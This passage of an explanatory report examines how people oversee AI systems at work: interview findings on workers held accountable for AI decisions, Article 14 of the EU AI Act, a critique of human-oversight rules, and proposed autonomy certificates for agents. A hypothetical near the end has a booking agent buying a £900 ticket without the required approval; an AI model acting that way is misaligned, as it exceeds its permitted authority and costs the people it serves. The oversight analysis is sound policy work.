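| Arbiter (banking) | The system | Explaining the system's decision to the customer | Reasons and alternatives to pass on, and a way to add missing facts |
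| Manager (management) | The system, unless someone objects | Any departure from what the system recommends | A way to see and challenge patterns over time |

Lee and colleagues call the mismatch in the second and third roles an "accountability-authority asymmetry". Workers remain accountable for outcomes after some or all of the authority over those outcomes has moved to an AI system.

One bank loan officer saw the system approve a loan for one of two friends in very similar situations and refuse the other, and could only apologise. Others described customers whose bankruptcies had followed medical insurance problems or natural disasters. Staff thought these circumstances should count, but the system gave them little way to record an exception. An explanation written for the banker would solve only part of this problem, because customers wanted to know what they could change to get a loan.

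The asymmetry can also arise when a worker is free to overrule the system. The recruitment director could reject the AI's recommendation, but said that choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending". On the scale of user roles, he might count as an operator who only takes advice. In practice, he had to explain his choice only when he disagreed with the system, which gave him a strong reason to agree.

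The crew members cared more about patterns than about single decisions. One wanted to know why the scheduling system always put the same colleague at the bar and whether it was rewarding speed, which an explanation of one day's assignment would not answer. Staff sometimes ignored the system until someone came to check. A supply chain analyst complained that people who ignored the system's output disrupted everyone else's work.

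Lee and colleagues' sixteen interviews cannot show how common these problems are. Each role came from a single field, so the study cannot separate the effect of the AI's role from other differences between hospitals, banks and shift work. The study also included systems that follow fixed rules, which are far simpler than current AI agents.

The bank's staff lost authority to the people who chose the lending system and decided that staff could not overrule it, so it is also a little misleading to say that authority moved to the AI. Talk of what "the system" decided can hide this, much as Shneiderman feared in the 1990s. The bank could reduce the asymmetry without changing the software, by letting a loan officer refer an unusual case to someone who can reverse the decision.

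### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets rules on this for "high-risk" systems, which include many used to assess people's creditworthiness, select job applicants, or allocate tasks according to workers' behaviour or personal traits. In Europe, it would probably cover several of the systems in Lee's interviews, but it usually wouldn't cover an assistant that manages one person's calendar.

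Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
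- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A bank would have difficulty meeting that requirement if it made staff responsible for a lending system but gave them no power to challenge the system's decisions.

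The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the compliance date for most of the listed uses, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products, such as medical devices, that other safety laws cover. In 2026 the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Under that timetable, companies do not yet have to comply with Article 14 as of December 2026.

The legal scholar Ben Green objected to rules of this kind before the Act passed. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies call for, because they defer to bad advice and override good advice. He also argued that the policies make matters worse by creating a false sense of security. An agency can adopt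 a flawed algorithm on the grounds that a person will check it, then blame that person when it does harm.

Green would put the burden on the institution. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

Experiments since then support the first part of Green's objection. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and physicians followed poor sepsis recommendations about as readily as good ones. Telling supervisors about automation bias, as Article 14 in effect requires, will probably not remove it. His objection is weaker against the requirements for a stop button and a way to reverse a decision. These help even an inattentive supervisor, who may learn of a mistake from a customer's complaint. Article 14 also requires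 oversight to be effective, so a regulator could demand the kind of evidence Green wants. His fears would be justified if the regulator instead accepted a named supervisor and a training certificate.

Occasional approvals are also poorly suited to overseeing long-running agents. Safin and Balta cite research on public bodies whose compliance units each review their own area periodically, while an agent may work continuously across several departments.

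### Autonomy certificates

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes autonomy certificates as a way to check an agent's autonomy before anyone uses it. A certificate would be a digital document stating the highest of the five levels at which the agent may operate with a particular model, instructions and tools in a particular environment. Other developers and agents could read it before working with the agent.

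To get a certificate, a developer would give an independent body a private copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument with evidence that the agent behaves at the stated level of autonomy and no higher. The body would run its own tests, then issue the certificate or ask for changes. Feng and colleagues suggest that a government agency, a nonprofit or a company could fill this role, and name the UK AI Security Institute and the evaluator METR as examples.

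Certificates could help someone who combines agents from several developers. A group of only level 1 agents would achieve little because each would wait for instructions. If all the agents were at level 5, they might hardly communicate, and the group would be hard to steer or audit.

The certificates would be hard to keep up to date. A new tool or environment can change how an agent involves its user, so the developer would have to renew the certificate each time, with a faster procedure for minor changes. Developers now update models every few months, and users of always-on agents connect new apps themselves. Either the certificate would lapse whenever a user connected an app, or the certifying body would have to test many combinations in advance.

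User settings are another problem for certification, because changing one setting can take a coding agent from asking about every command to asking about none. If the certificate covers the most permissive setting, nearly every coding agent will be at level 5 and the label will do little to distinguish them. If it caps the agent at level 4, the developer has to remove that setting, and users lose a choice they may have good reasons to make.

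A certified level also depends on what the user does. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can earn money by itself after one click of approval is about as risky as one that needs no click. A level 4 certificate would guarantee only that the agent asks for approval, so a user could still approve without reading the request. Testing would also be expensive, since Feng and colleagues' assisted evaluation may take several rounds.

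A certificate could still help settle who answers for a mistake. If the booking agent's level 4 certificate listed purchases as needing approval, and the agent bought a £900 ticket without asking, the employee could show that the product had not behaved as its developer promised. If the employer had switched off the approval requirement, the certificate would be evidence against the employer.
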